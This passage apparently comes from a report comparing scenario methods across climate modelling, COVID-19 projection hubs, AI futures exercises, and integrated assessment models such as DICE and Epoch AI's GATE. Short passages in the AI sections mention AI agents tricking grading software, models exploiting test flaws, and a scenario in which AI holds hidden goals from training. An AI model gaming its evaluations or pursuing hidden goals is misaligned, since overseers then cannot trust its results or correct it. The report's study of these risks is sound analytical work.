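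Dropping the hottest scenario doesn't remove the risk of extreme warming. Under the Medium scenario, which assumes no new policies and no rollback of existing ones, Hausfather finds about a 3% chance of passing 4 °C by 2100 and a 25% chance by 2150. Under the High scenario, about a fifth of his runs pass 5 °C by 2150.

### Why no scenario has a probability

Those percentages concern the climate's response to a given amount of emissions. Nobody involved in CMIP7 offers a probability for the emissions themselves. Several research groups have published probabilistic projections, but van Vuuren and colleagues decline to use them because the projections depend on methods and judgements that the field doesn't share. They require only that each scenario be plausible, meaning its likelihood isn't negligible, and they admit that plausibility is subjective. They expect High and Very Low to be less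 likely than the scenarios between them, and warn that the real future may fall outside the range.

Counting scenarios doesn't give the odds of an outcome. When researchers developed RCP8.5 in 2007, they meant it to represent the top tenth of the scenarios then available. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* points out that this never gave the world a 10% chance of exceeding 8.5 watts per square metre, because the modellers hadn't designed those scenarios to be equally likely. If researchers had published a hundred more papers about a coal boom, the count would have made a boom look more probable, even though its actual likelihood hadn't changed.

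The problem with refusing to give odds is that readers supply their own. Many treated RCP8.5 as a forecast of a world without climate policy. Hausfather, Peters and Forster recount in *On the death of RCP8.5* that when the new set of scenarios left it out, the US president posted that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" A scenario isn't a prediction, so it can't be wrong in that sense, but an engineer choosing the height of a sea wall still needs some idea of how likely each future is. Van Vuuren and colleagues leave estimating those likelihoods to later research.

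### Ensembles of opportunity

CMIP7's organisers designed their seven scenarios as a set, whereas the IPCC's working group on cutting emissions uses a far larger collection that nobody designed. According to Nappo's *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble*, research teams submit whatever scenarios they have, and the IPCC accepts any that cover the basic variables and match past observations, with no limit on how many can come from one model. Climate researchers call the result an ensemble of opportunity.

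The trouble starts when someone takes an average. Suppose that ten scenarios meet a climate target, and that one team, which likes to run small variations, submitted eight of them. All eight reach net-zero emissions in 2050. Two other teams submitted one scenario each, with dates of 2060 and 2070. The plain average is

(8 × 2050 + 2060 + 2070) / 10 = 2053,

but giving each team equal weight yields 2060. A government that adopts the first figure as its target is mostly following one team's habits. The numbers here are invented, but the problem is real. For its 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming, the IPCC left 13 nearly identical scenarios from one group out of its emissions statistics, while keeping them for other parts of the analysis.

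*A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles* (Beath, Smith and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing such case-by-case fixes with explicit weights. A scenario gets more weight if it is relevant to the question, its modelling meets set standards and it differs from the others. Applying these weights to the latest IPCC database reduced the influence of the most heavily represented models and studies and changed the dates for reaching net zero. The idea has a good precedent in climate physics, where researchers already give less weight to models that closely resemble each other.

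But someone has to choose the weights, and Nappo argues that the IPCC's loose approach exists partly to spare its authors that kind of choice. Deciding whose scenarios deserve attention is political, and the IPCC has a mandate to stay neutral on policy. Nappo still leans towards reform, because the present approach serves some users better than others and doesn't cover the full range of uncertainty. Weighting can't fill that gap in coverage, since it only redistributes influence among scenarios already submitted. The IPCC would have to request the missing scenarios, as the organisers of CMIP7 did.

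### The COVID-19 hub

American epidemiologists tried the method on a much faster-moving risk. In April 2020 they set up a hub that combined forecasts of COVID-19 one to four weeks ahead. Longer forecasts depended too much on new variants and on how people would behave, so in December 2020 they founded the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub. It made assumptions about the main unknowns and projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths over the following three to twelve months.

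Nearly every round had four scenarios arranged in a two-by-two grid. One axis might set vaccine coverage at 70% or 80%, and the other might make a new variant more or less transmissible. Between four and nine teams ran all four combinations through their own models, and the hub pooled the results by averaging the models' probabilities rather than the ends of their ranges. If one model projects 100 to 200 deaths in a week and another projects 400 to 500, averaging the ends gives 250 to 350, which matches neither projection. Averaging the probabilities keeps both ranges in the pooled result. From its fourth round, the hub also dropped the most extreme values.

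Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, compared 14 public rounds of projections with what happened. To separate errors in the assumptions from errors in the models, they discarded the weeks after an unforeseen variant had become dominant, then kept the scenarios closest to reality. That left 31% of the original material for judging the models.

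The hub chose its assumptions fairly well. The real values fell between the chosen ones on 14 of the 19 axes that the evaluators could check. The pooled projections were overconfident, but less so than a typical single model. Their 95% intervals contained the true figure only about 79% of the time, compared with about 40% for the single model. The pooled projections beat a naive model, which assumes the epidemic stays at its current level, by 39 to 58%. They did worse than the four-week forecasts, which used newer data.

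The hub's projections were weakest when a warning would have been most useful. Its central projection showed growth in only 24% of the periods when the epidemic was growing. The hub also missed the size and timing of the Delta wave, although its assumptions about how easily Delta spread were about right. In 43% of comparisons, the scenarios closest to reality didn't produce the best projections, so some of the hub's successes were luck.

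The hub was still useful to health officials, who used two rounds in deciding to recommend a new booster to a wide range of ages in September 2022. For that decision, the difference between a scenario with boosters and one without mattered more than the exact number of deaths in either. Other groups have since copied the design for other diseases, and *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* describes shared software that would let epidemiologists set up the next hub faster.

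### AI futures

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which describes five futures for British policymakers to test their plans against. The method, called morphological analysis, dates from the office's first set of scenarios in 2023. Its analysts chose five major uncertainties, including capability, safety and geopolitics, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five most varied and informative. For the 2026 update the office separated labour displacement from adoption, which made six uncertainties, and rewrote every story.

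Progress slows in two of the new scenarios. In Slow Burn, people use AI cautiously and it causes little disruption. In Open Frontier, open-weight models nearly catch up with closed ones and criminals exploit them. Two more continue the present trend, one with humans still involved in most tasks and the other with widespread job losses. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 and has hidden goals that it picked up in training. The office gives no likelihoods for the five scenarios, and it leaves British government action out of all of them so that officials can add a policy and think through what it would change.

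*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), the OECD's version, concentrates on capability. It sets out four classes of scenario for AI in 2030. If progress stalls, AI handles tasks that take a person hours, with a lot of supervision. If progress slows, AI handles well-defined tasks that take hours or days. If it continues, AI does professional work that takes a month. If it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people in most or all respects. The paper scores each class on nine abilities, from language to robotics, using five levels for each. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the evidence can't rule out any of the four classes, and they too decline to give probabilities.

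The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, took the most from climate research. It cites the SSPs as an example of how to combine stories with rigorous modelling, and like them it started from a list of underlying drivers. Its researchers reduced 25 drivers to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. These allow 2^9 = 512 combinations. The researchers discarded most of them, grouped the rest and, after expert feedback, ended up with the five scenarios in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). The scenarios range from a plateau to a takeoff, with year-by-year narratives and alternative endings.

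The centre left out plausible futures in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it judged the misuse cases more relevant to policy. That is reasonable for a planning exercise, but it means that how often open models lead to disaster in these scenarios reflects the selection rather than the likelihood of disaster. Ensembles of opportunity have a similar problem, although here the editors chose the bias deliberately and disclosed it.

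The three AI scenario sets are not independent of one another. Hobbs and Docherty gave feedback on the centre's scenarios before writing the OECD's. The centre saw the British government's use of morphological analysis as support for its own use of the method, and all three teams drew on data from Epoch AI. Under Beath and colleagues' diversity criterion, agreement among the sets would be weaker evidence than it appears.

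### The Plateau in 2026

Özcan and colleagues published their scenarios in July 2025, so the first year and a half can now be checked. Their Plateau scenario is the most useful one to check because its claims about 2026 are definite. In it, high-quality training data runs out, investors lose interest, AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them, and progress has largely flattened by late 2026.

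Parts of this story happened. In it, coding agents become routine in software teams by mid-2026, and in June 2026 the Government Office for Science reported that AI had already transformed software development. Models do exploit flaws in tests, as the cheating experiment in the previous section showed. In the story, the largest models also use well over 10^27 FLOP of training compute by mid-2026, which is hard to check because developers rarely publish the figure.

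The Plateau's central claims failed. The Government Office for Science found that investment had expanded significantly rather than dried up, with spending by the largest technology firms more than doubling between 2023 and 2025. Capabilities didn't flatten either. The near-perfect score on FrontierMath Tier 4 is consistent with the Plateau, which allows for striking gains in mathematics and coding, where software can check the answers, but rules out broad transfer of those gains to unfamiliar problems. The steep rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 is better evidence against it, because that test uses unfamiliar environments.

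This doesn't discredit the exercise, because a scenario isn't a forecast. Özcan and colleagues' Diplomacy branch, in which capabilities outpace safety work and companies hold back their strongest models, seems to resemble 2026 much more closely. But someone using the set today has to delete one branch or move its start date. The same applies to the OECD's stalled class, in which progress hits fundamental limits after 2025. Progress could still stall in 2027, but at a much higher level, and a government would need to prepare for different things.

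### What the method needs

Climate scenarios work as a scientific tool because they share one quantity, tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted. Every integrated assessment model projects it, every Earth system model can use it as an input, and anyone can compare a scenario with measured emissions. The COVID-19 hub had close equivalents in vaccine coverage and the transmissibility of variants, but it couldn't measure how far people followed rules on masks and distancing.

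AI has no agreed counterpart. Compute is the easiest to measure, but the Centre for Future Generations warns that capability doesn't rise directly with compute. The OECD uses nine abilities and the Government Office for Science uses its own five-point scales, and nobody can convert one into the other. Their lowest levels also differ, since the Government Office for Science's lowest capability score for 2030 still means systems substantially better than those of 2026, while the OECD's lowest class stays near the level of 2025. The best candidate for a common measure is the length of task that AI can complete, which both organisations use in their scenarios. But the Government Office for Science cautions that this measure covers well-structured work such as software engineering and gives little information about messier jobs.

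The method also needs a tested model that links the driver to the harm. Climate science has a good model of the link from emissions to temperature. Hausfather's simple climate model, for example, has 841 versions, which researchers selected to match past warming and ocean heat content. The link from temperature to human loss is much less certain. The COVID-19 hub went further in one respect, because its models projected hospital admissions and deaths, and evaluators could score those projections.

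No such model exists for AI, so the Centre for Future Generations chose numbers to fit its scenarios. It assumed that training compute would initially grow 2.5 times a year in the Plateau and 3.5 times in the takeoff, with growth slowing in later years. It also gave each scenario a yearly score on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. Climate researchers, by contrast, calculate temperature from emissions and can get a result that the scenario's writer didn't expect. The centre acknowledges that its figures are descriptions. They help a reader compare the scenarios, but they add no evidence that any of them could happen. AI policy has borrowed only the storytelling half of the climate method. An official can use it to examine whether a licensing rule would still work if open-weight models became widespread, but not to estimate how much harm the rule would prevent.

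Finally, a scenario has to stay relevant for longer than it takes to write. The climate community only just managed this in its last round. Its modellers began producing data in 2015 and the climate runs finished in 2020, by which time several of the projected years had passed. For CMIP7, planning began in June 2023 and the emissions data came out in September 2026, but emissions change slowly enough that the scenarios should stay useful for years. However, researchers at SEI, an environmental institute in Stockholm, and Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University argue in the journal *One Earth* that AI could affect all the drivers of the SSPs and quickly make them obsolete, so the SSPs need to take better account of it. The latest update of the SSPs lowered income per person in 2100 by 10 to 25% in most pathways, which is hard to reconcile with an AI boom.

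The COVID-19 hub took an average of five weeks to publish projections after finalising its assumptions, and its scenarios then stayed valid for an average of 22 weeks before an unforeseen variant made them outdated. This was usually fast enough, but Omicron arrived while the hub was preparing one round, and that round was never released. Afterwards the organisers reserved a scenario axis for a hypothetical variant that could evade immunity, and later they replaced named variants with broad categories. The evaluators judged that these later scenarios stayed valid throughout.

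AI scenarios have a worse ratio. The Centre for Future Generations spent eight months on its set and published it three months later, while warning that one or two months of events could substantially change the trajectories. The British government wrote its first set in 2023, released it in April 2025 and had replaced it by June 2026. The OECD paper, with evidence up to October 2025, charts a doubling of task length every seven months. According to figures that the Government Office for Science takes from METR, models could complete software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. A seven-month doubling from there gives

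4 × 2^(23/7) ≈ 39 minutes

by February 2026, the month the OECD published. METR's figure for that month was 12 hours. Single measurements of this kind are noisy, but that is a large gap for a paper that had just come out.

The broad parts of these scenario sets have aged better than the detailed ones. The British analysts rewrote all their stories but kept nearly the same list of uncertainties, and the COVID-19 hub similarly benefited from replacing named variants with categories. The hub may be the better model for AI in other ways too, because it worked in short rounds, varied two things at a time and stated most of its assumptions precisely enough for someone to score them later. The Centre for Future Generations already has nine questions that would suit this approach, several of which include a number. One is whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading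 Chinese one, and another is whether anyone has released the weights of a model trained with more than 10^27 FLOP. Analysts could revisit such questions every few months without rewriting the stories around them.

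## Integrated assessment models: from the climate economy to AI automation

The AI scenario sets lack a tested model that links a driver, such as compute, to the harm it might do. Climate economists have worked on such models since about 1990. The Yale economist William Nordhaus built the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy (DICE) to compare the cost of cutting emissions with the cost of the damage they cause, and he shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for this work. DICE is an integrated assessment model (IAM), like the models that produce emissions scenarios, but it centers on the effect of warming on the economy, which the scenario teams leave out. In 2025 Epoch AI applied much of the same mathematics to the automation of work by AI, and it also called its model an IAM.

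### The DICE loop

DICE treats the world as one economy that makes one product, which people can either consume or invest. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes the current version, DICE-2023, which runs in five-year steps.

Each step starts with output, which depends on the amount of capital, the number of workers and their productivity. The model calculates emissions by multiplying output by the carbon dioxide emitted per dollar of output, which initially falls by 1.5% a year, and subtracting the emissions that policy prevents. The remaining emissions enter a simplified carbon cycle, in which the land and oceans absorb a smaller share as they fill up. The carbon dioxide left in the air traps heat, and each doubling of its concentration eventually raises the temperature by 3 °C. Warming then destroys a fraction of output. People consume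 or invest what remains, and the investment helps to determine output in the next step.

In symbols, output after losses is

(1 − Λ) × (1 − Ω) × *A* × *K*^0.3 × *L*^0.7,

where *K* is capital, *L* is labour, *A* is productivity, Ω is the fraction of output lost to climate damage and Λ is the fraction spent on cutting emissions. The first cuts are cheap and the last ones expensive. Eliminating all emissions in 2020 would have cost about 11% of world output, but eliminating half would have cost only

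0.109 × 0.5^2.6 ≈ 0.018,

or 1.8%.

A computer then searches for the path of saving and emissions cuts that produces the most welfare over several centuries. Welfare is the benefit people get from consumption, added up over everyone, with less weight on later generations and on extra dollars for people who are already rich. Economists call the imaginary decision-maker who chooses this path a social planner. Barrage and Nordhaus can also run the model without the planner, holding climate policy near its present strength (equivalent to a worldwide carbon price of about $6 a tonne).

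### How much a degree costs

The equation for Ω is the damage function, and the results depend heavily on it. In the working-paper version of the study, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) set it at

Ω = 0.003467 × *T*²,

where *T* is warming in degrees Celsius since 1765. At 3 °C the loss is 0.003467 × 9, or 3.1% of output. At 6 °C it is 0.003467 × 36, or 12.5%.

These losses are small for so much warming. If the economy grows at 2% a year, a world 6 °C hotter, with output 12.5% lower, would reach any given level of income less than seven years later than a world with no warming. On this curve, output doesn't fall by half until warming reaches 12 °C. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber estimated in 2010 that 11 to 12 °C of warming would expose the places where most people now live to heat that the human body cannot survive.

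Barrage and Nordhaus calibrated the curve for warming of 1 to 4 °C and attached what they call a warning label for anything higher. But warming exceeds 4 °C in some of the futures that matter most, including the hotter runs of the Medium climate scenario.

Even below 4 °C, the number 0.003467 rests partly on judgement. Barrage and Nordhaus derived it from three estimates of the loss at 3 °C. A survey of published studies, which generally omit extreme events, social unrest, species loss and ocean acidification, gave 1.6% of output. A separate study of tipping points added 1%. The last 0.5% is the modellers' own judgement of what the other two estimates leave out. The total of 3.1% is almost double the figure in the 2016 version of DICE.

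The damage function also depends only on the current temperature. It assigns the same damage to a degree of warming over twenty years as to a degree over two hundred, although farmers and cities would have much less time to adapt to the faster warming.

### A price for a tonne of carbon

Governments mostly use IAMs to calculate the social cost of carbon, the damage in dollars from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. An economist runs the model twice, the second time with a little more carbon dioxide, and adds up the difference in consumption over the following centuries. An agency can then multiply this figure by the tonnes a regulation would prevent and compare the result with the regulation's cost.

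Most of the damage occurs far in the future, so the answer depends on the discount rate, the percentage by which the analyst reduces future losses for each year of delay. Damage of $100 a century from now counts as $13.80 today at a rate of 2%, $5.20 at 3% and 12 cents at 7%.

The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) traces how US administrations have used this number. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began using it after a 2008 federal court ruling on fuel efficiency, and the Obama administration set up a working group to agree on one set of values.

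| Year | Dollars per tonne | Discount rate | Damage counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | 50 | 2.5% | Worldwide |
| 2019 | 1 to 8 | 7% to 3% | United States only |
| 2021 | 89 | 2.5% | Worldwide |
| 2023 | 140 to 380 | 2.5% to 1.5% | Worldwide |

The values for 2010, 2021 and 2023 are for a tonne emitted in 2030. They are in different years' prices, so small differences between them mean little. The large differences come mainly from two choices that climate science can't settle: how much weight to give future generations, and whether to count harm to foreigners. Between 2021 and 2023, better models and data raised the value at a 2.5% discount rate by a little over half. Cutting the rate from 2.5% to 1.5% then multiplied it by 2.7.

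Newer evidence did point to a higher social cost of CO2, though. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* updated the population projections, climate model, damage functions and discounting together, and estimated the cost at $185 a tonne, with a range of $44 to $413. The official figure at the time was $51.

In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the working group and withdrew its estimates. That May, a White House memo, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025), told agencies not to put a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a statute plainly required it, and predicted that such cases would be "few to none". It justified this by listing eight sources of uncertainty. Barrage and Nordhaus would recognise several of them, including the discount rate and the link between climate and the economy, but not the first, which is whether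 human emissions are changing the climate at all.

In February 2026 EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, and it expected the repeal to add 8.3 billion tonnes of emissions by 2055. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) reports that EPA's analysis assigned no cost to the climate effects of those emissions. EPA ran four scenarios for the repeal. In the worst, the country lost $180 billion overall, and in the best it gained $920 billion. The Biden administration had used a value of $190 a tonne, as Chemnick (2025) reported in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*. At that value, the extra emissions would cause roughly $1.6 trillion of damage, more than the net benefit in any of the four scenarios. For scale, Columbia Law School's *Responding to EPA’s Claim* (2026) puts the damage from all American vehicle emissions at about $415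 billion a year, using EPA's 2023 values.

Two years earlier, EPA had estimated that adopting the latest of these standards would bring net benefits of about $2.3 trillion. EPA therefore found gains both from imposing the rules and, in three of four scenarios, from removing them. Omitting climate damage explains only part of the difference, because the two analyses also differ on fuel prices, tax credits and whether to count the health effects of dirtier air. But an agency that leaves out an uncertain cost in effect sets it at zero, a value that almost no estimate supports.

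### Pindyck's objection

The best-known case against these models is *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?*, a 2013 article by the MIT economist Robert Pindyck, who concluded that we learn very little from them. He argued that modellers choose the discount rate more or less arbitrarily, that the damage functions have no basis in theory or data, and that the models are useless for assessing catastrophe, which he considered the main reason to worry about emissions. He also thought the models were misleading, because a computer model with dozens of equations makes a guess look like a measurement.

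The part about damage functions is easy to demonstrate. Economic theory doesn't imply that damage should rise with the square of temperature rather than, say, the sixth power, and there is no record of losses from extreme warming to settle the matter. In 2012 the economist Martin Weitzman proposed a different curve,

Ω = 1 − 1 / (1 + (*T*/20.46)² + (*T*/6.081)^6.754),

which stays close to Nordhaus's at low temperatures and then climbs steeply.

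| Warming | Output lost, DICE-2023 | Output lost, Weitzman's curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 °C | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| 4 °C | 5.5% | 8.9% |
| 6 °C | 12.5% | 50% |
| 12 °C | 50% | 99% |

The two curves nearly coincide at 3 °C, where there is some evidence. At 6 °C, Nordhaus's quadratic curve implies losses comparable to a bad economic decade, while Weitzman's implies the loss of half the world economy, and nobody has data that could show which is right. Weitzman had no more evidence for his curve than Nordhaus had for his, and chose it to show what a pessimist could reasonably believe.

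Modellers have accepted much of this. Barrage and Nordhaus call damages the thorniest issue in climate economics and thank Pindyck for his comments. Their defence is that governments have to assume something about damages whenever they decide how much to spend on cutting emissions, and a model makes that assumption explicit, so other people can challenge it. Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock, two economists who had worked on climate policy in the Obama administration, argued in 2017 for improving the models instead of abandoning them. Pindyck favours taxing carbon, and has suggested asking experts directly how likely an extreme outcome is and how much it would be worth paying to avoid it.

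The defence works better for ordinary warming than for catastrophe. An analyst comparing two fuel standards needs some value for a tonne of carbon dioxide, and the difference between $100 and $200 is worth arguing over. Writing down an assumption about warming beyond 4 °C doesn't help much when there is no evidence to correct it.

Since 2013 economists have tried to replace judgement with data by measuring how past hot years affected output. There are now many more estimates, but not much agreement. In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published one of the most prominent in *Nature*. They used about 40 years of records from more than 1,600 regions and concluded that the world was already committed to a 19% loss of income by 2049, whatever happened to emissions. In DICE, 2 °C of warming causes a loss of 1.4%. A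 network of central banks built the new estimate into the scenarios that banks use to test themselves against climate risk.

In 2025 Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang found that faulty data from one country, Uzbekistan, had distorted the results of the study by Kotz and colleagues. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss in 2100 under high emissions fell from 62% to 23%. Christof Schötz showed that the study had also understated its uncertainty by treating neighbouring regions as more independent than they are. Kotz and colleagues corrected the data and the method and still found a loss of about 17% by mid-century, but with a wider range. They retracted the paper in December 2025 because the changes were too large for a correction.

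The episode partly supports Pindyck, because one country's bad records could move a global damage estimate by tens of percentage points. It also supports the modellers, because the data and code were open and outsiders found the mistake in a little over a year. They could not have found an equivalent mistake in the 0.5% that Barrage and Nordhaus added by judgement.

### From investment to automation

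*GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. The model starts from the same theory of economic growth as DICE, in which a planner divides output between consumption and investment. Nordhaus added the climate to that theory, while Epoch AI added three modules that link investment in AI to automation, and automation to output.

The first module turns money into effective compute, which is compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The planner can buy hardware or pay for research into better chips or algorithms. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip when Epoch AI wrote the paper, cost about $30,000 and performed roughly 3 × 10^22 operations a year, so a dollar bought about 10^18 operations a year. An algorithm that needs half as many operations makes every chip already in use twice as productive, while a better chip design helps only those who buy the new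 chips. Studies up to 2024 found that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given result every 9 to 16 months.

Several things slow the planner down. Research gets harder as chips and algorithms approach their physical limits. Building compute faster costs disproportionately more, partly because a chip factory takes around two years to complete. Hardware loses about 30% of its value a year. The model also caps the world's usable compute at 2 × 10^38 operations a year, far above today's level, to keep waste heat from warming the planet too much.

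The second module converts effective compute into automated tasks. It arranges all human work in a line, from the tasks that are easiest for AI to the hardest. The share that AI can do stays at its starting level until the largest training run reaches some threshold, then rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute until AI can do everything. Suppose AI starts with 10% of tasks, progress resumes at 10^30 operations and full automation takes 10^36. A training run of 10^33 operations, halfway along the logarithmic scale, then automates

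0.10 + 0.90 × 3/6 = 0.55,

or 55% of tasks. These numbers are invented, but Epoch AI also has to choose the threshold and the endpoint without being able to observe either, and calls the compute needed for automation highly uncertain.

Companies can also get more out of a trained model by letting it compute for longer on each problem. In one of Epoch AI's examples, a hundredfold increase in running time has the same effect as a tenfold larger training run. The planner uses any compute not spent on training to run "digital workers", copies of the model that each do as much of a task as one person would.

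The third module combines people, digital workers, ordinary capital and natural resources to produce output. GATE assumes that tasks are complements, so a shortage of one holds back the rest. A hospital with unlimited AI diagnosis still needs somebody to move the patients. Suppose the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can stand in for another, is 0.5, and AI does half of all tasks in unlimited quantities. The economy's total labour input then only quadruples if everyone who did those tasks moves to the other half, and only doubles if nobody can change jobs. This limit disappears as automation approaches 100%, because the planner can then add workers by building more computers. Part of the extra output goes back into more chips and research.

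### Growth of up to twenty times the average

Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* (2025) reports that investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, about fifty times the level at the time. In the model, even with cautious assumptions about research, the world accumulates enough effective compute within two decades to automate most tasks. Meanwhile, the economy grows at 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year, or roughly 6% to 60%. It would double in about twelve years at 6% and in about eighteen months at 60%.

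Under the model's default settings, the world immediately spends 20% of its output, nearly $20 trillion a year, on AI. Epoch AI calls this unrealistic and advises readers to treat the results as a qualitative description of how automation might unfold. It also says in its user guide that the results aren't its own forecasts.

The planner spends immediately because it has perfect foresight in the basic version, so it can see that full automation is coming and that early investment will pay off. An optional add-on makes the planner unsure whether automation will stall partway, but this doubt is always mistaken because Epoch AI kept the assumption that the true curve ends in full automation. Users can change when that happens and how fast, but can't simulate the plateau that both the OECD and the Centre for Future Generations included among their scenarios. The high growth rates therefore show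 only how an economy would behave if enough compute could automate everything.

Pindyck's objection applies to GATE's automation curve at least as well as to the damage function. Epoch AI chose a straight line because it is easy to work with, and most of the line covers amounts of compute that nobody has yet used. DICE's modellers can at least check the climate half of their model against more than a century of temperature records. GATE is also harder to test because it doesn't calculate wages, interest rates or other prices. Epoch AI would like to add these, partly because markets react early to what investors expect, which would let economists compare the model with reality sooner.

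Epoch AI asked outsiders to review the paper and published their comments on its website. Ben Golub, an economist at Northwestern University, recommended publication and praised the paper for treating hardware and software differently, which he hadn't seen in earlier economic models. His main reservation is that GATE uses a single constant for how people and AI complement each other. An AI that starts by doing routine work for an experienced lawyer may later supervise or replace that lawyer, and Golub thinks changes of this kind could overturn many of the model's qualitative results.

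Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, was much less satisfied. Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan* reports his view that some of the assumptions are "fatal" because they in effect ignore AI that thinks faster or better than people. Such an AI might speed up AI research or find quicker ways to build chip factories. When Greenblatt ran the model's 95th-percentile scenario, meant to be near the extreme, it was much less aggressive than what he considers the middle case. He spent about three hours on the review and wasn't always sure what the model covered. But part of his complaint is clearly right, because GATE holds the general level of technology outside AI fixed and so excludes any scientific discoveries AI might make.

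Epoch AI acknowledges that omission and says it makes GATE's projected growth too slow. It also acknowledges that GATE makes growth too fast by letting software replace people in every job, including jobs that would need a robot. Neither Epoch AI nor the reviewers can say which error is larger.

### A loop without a damage term

GATE keeps most of the structure of a climate IAM: the growth theory, the planner, the discounted sum of consumption and the feedback from output to investment. It drops the feedback that Nordhaus built DICE to model, in which growth produces emissions that eventually reduce growth. Growth in GATE produces compute, which produces more growth. The output equation has no equivalent of Ω, the damage term in DICE, and the only physical side effect included, waste heat, just limits how much compute people can use. The omission is consistent with Epoch AI's aim of modeling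 automation, but the phrase "integrated assessment" may lead a policymaker to expect an assessment of harms as well.

The gap matters most when someone uses the model to judge a policy. Epoch AI suggests that users could simulate a legal cap on the size of training runs. Since AI does no damage in GATE, a cap can slow automation but can't prevent harm, so it will look like a pure loss however dangerous the largest models are. EPA's 2026 analysis had the same defect, because it counted what the vehicle standards cost but assigned no value to the warming they would have prevented.

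Golub noticed the omission and points out that AI research has harmful side effects that the companies doing it don't bear, including loss of control of weapons and biohazards, and political instability. GATE's optional adjustment for side effects covers only a beneficial one, knowledge that spills over to other firms, so using it can only lead to the conclusion that society invests too little in AI. Golub thinks the opposite may be true, and calls a study of such distortions the "lowest-hanging fruit" for extending the model.

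The single planner is a fault that GATE inherited from DICE, and it is more serious in GATE. No one plans the whole world economy, and countries fail to cut emissions partly because each hopes the others will. Climate economists can allow for this to some extent by running DICE with existing policies or by using RICE, a sister model that divides the world into regions. GATE has no version with competing firms, so it can't represent a firm releasing a model early because a rival is about to, or building a data centre mainly to keep a competitor from dominating the market. Epoch AI concedes that this omission may misrepresent the pace of progress. The model also can't show whether competition leads companies to neglect safety, one of the main reasons people give for regulating them.

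One recent model combines AI with a damage function, but AI can harm people in it only by emitting carbon dioxide. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, added an AI sector to DICE-2023. Under weak climate policy, AI adds 0.1 °C of warming by 2100 if it affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, and 0.8 °C if it resembles a new industrial revolution. Total warming in the second case reaches 4.2 °C, just outside the range for which Barrage and Nordhaus trust their damage function. The climate costs cancel about a fifth of AI's economic gains in the first case and a quarter in the second. A well-chosen carbon tax reduces both shares to below 4%.

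Adding an AI damage function to GATE would take only simple algebra, but choosing its shape would be much harder. Barrage and Nordhaus could start from dozens of studies of moderate warming, and disagree with Weitzman about more extreme warming. AI has no comparable range of moderate harm with agreed measurements. Effective compute would also be a doubtful input, since it is a poor proxy for capability, and two equally capable models can differ greatly in how safely they behave. Finally, Ω removes a share of each year's output. That suits recurring losses from fraud or cyberattacks, but it is a poor way to represent human extinction, which would end output altogether.

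## Cost-benefit analysis of a catastrophe

Economists can weigh a catastrophe such as human extinction by assigning it a probability, valuing what it would destroy, and comparing the expected loss with the cost of prevention. Governments routinely make this kind of calculation for small risks. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life, and US agencies use about $10 million or more to evaluate safety rules.

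Cost-benefit analysis is much harder for the end of civilisation, because nobody has data on the probability and the loss may be so large that it outweighs every other number in the calculation.

### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that the expected loss from climate change may have no upper limit. He began with 22 studies of climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. Together they implied roughly a 5% chance that sensitivity exceeds 7 °C and a 1% chance that it exceeds 10 °C. After allowing for the gases that thawing soils might release, he estimated a 5% chance that warming would pass 10 °C within about two centuries and a 1% chance that it would pass 20 °C. He called these numbers wildly uncertain. The IPCC has since narrowed the range, judging in 2021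 that sensitivity was very likely between 2 and 5 °C. Weitzman's argument doesn't depend on his exact figures, though, because it concerns what happens when nobody can pin down the extremes.

The argument also depends on how much people mind being poor. Economists often measure the benefit of consuming an amount *c* as

*u*(*c*) = *c*^(1 − α) / (1 − α),

where α is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. The higher α is, the faster extra consumption loses its value and the more a large loss hurts. When α is above 1, *u* falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.

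Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives a simplified version of the mathematics. Suppose that near zero, the probability density of consumption is proportional to *c*^*k*, so that a small *k* means a fat tail. Now imagine a series of disasters, each leaving people with a tenth of what the one before would have left. Each step multiplies the loss of utility by 10^(α − 1) and divides the probability by 10^(*k* + 1). The expected loss from each disaster is therefore the previous one multiplied by

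10^(α − 1) / 10^(*k* + 1) = 10^(α − *k* − 2).

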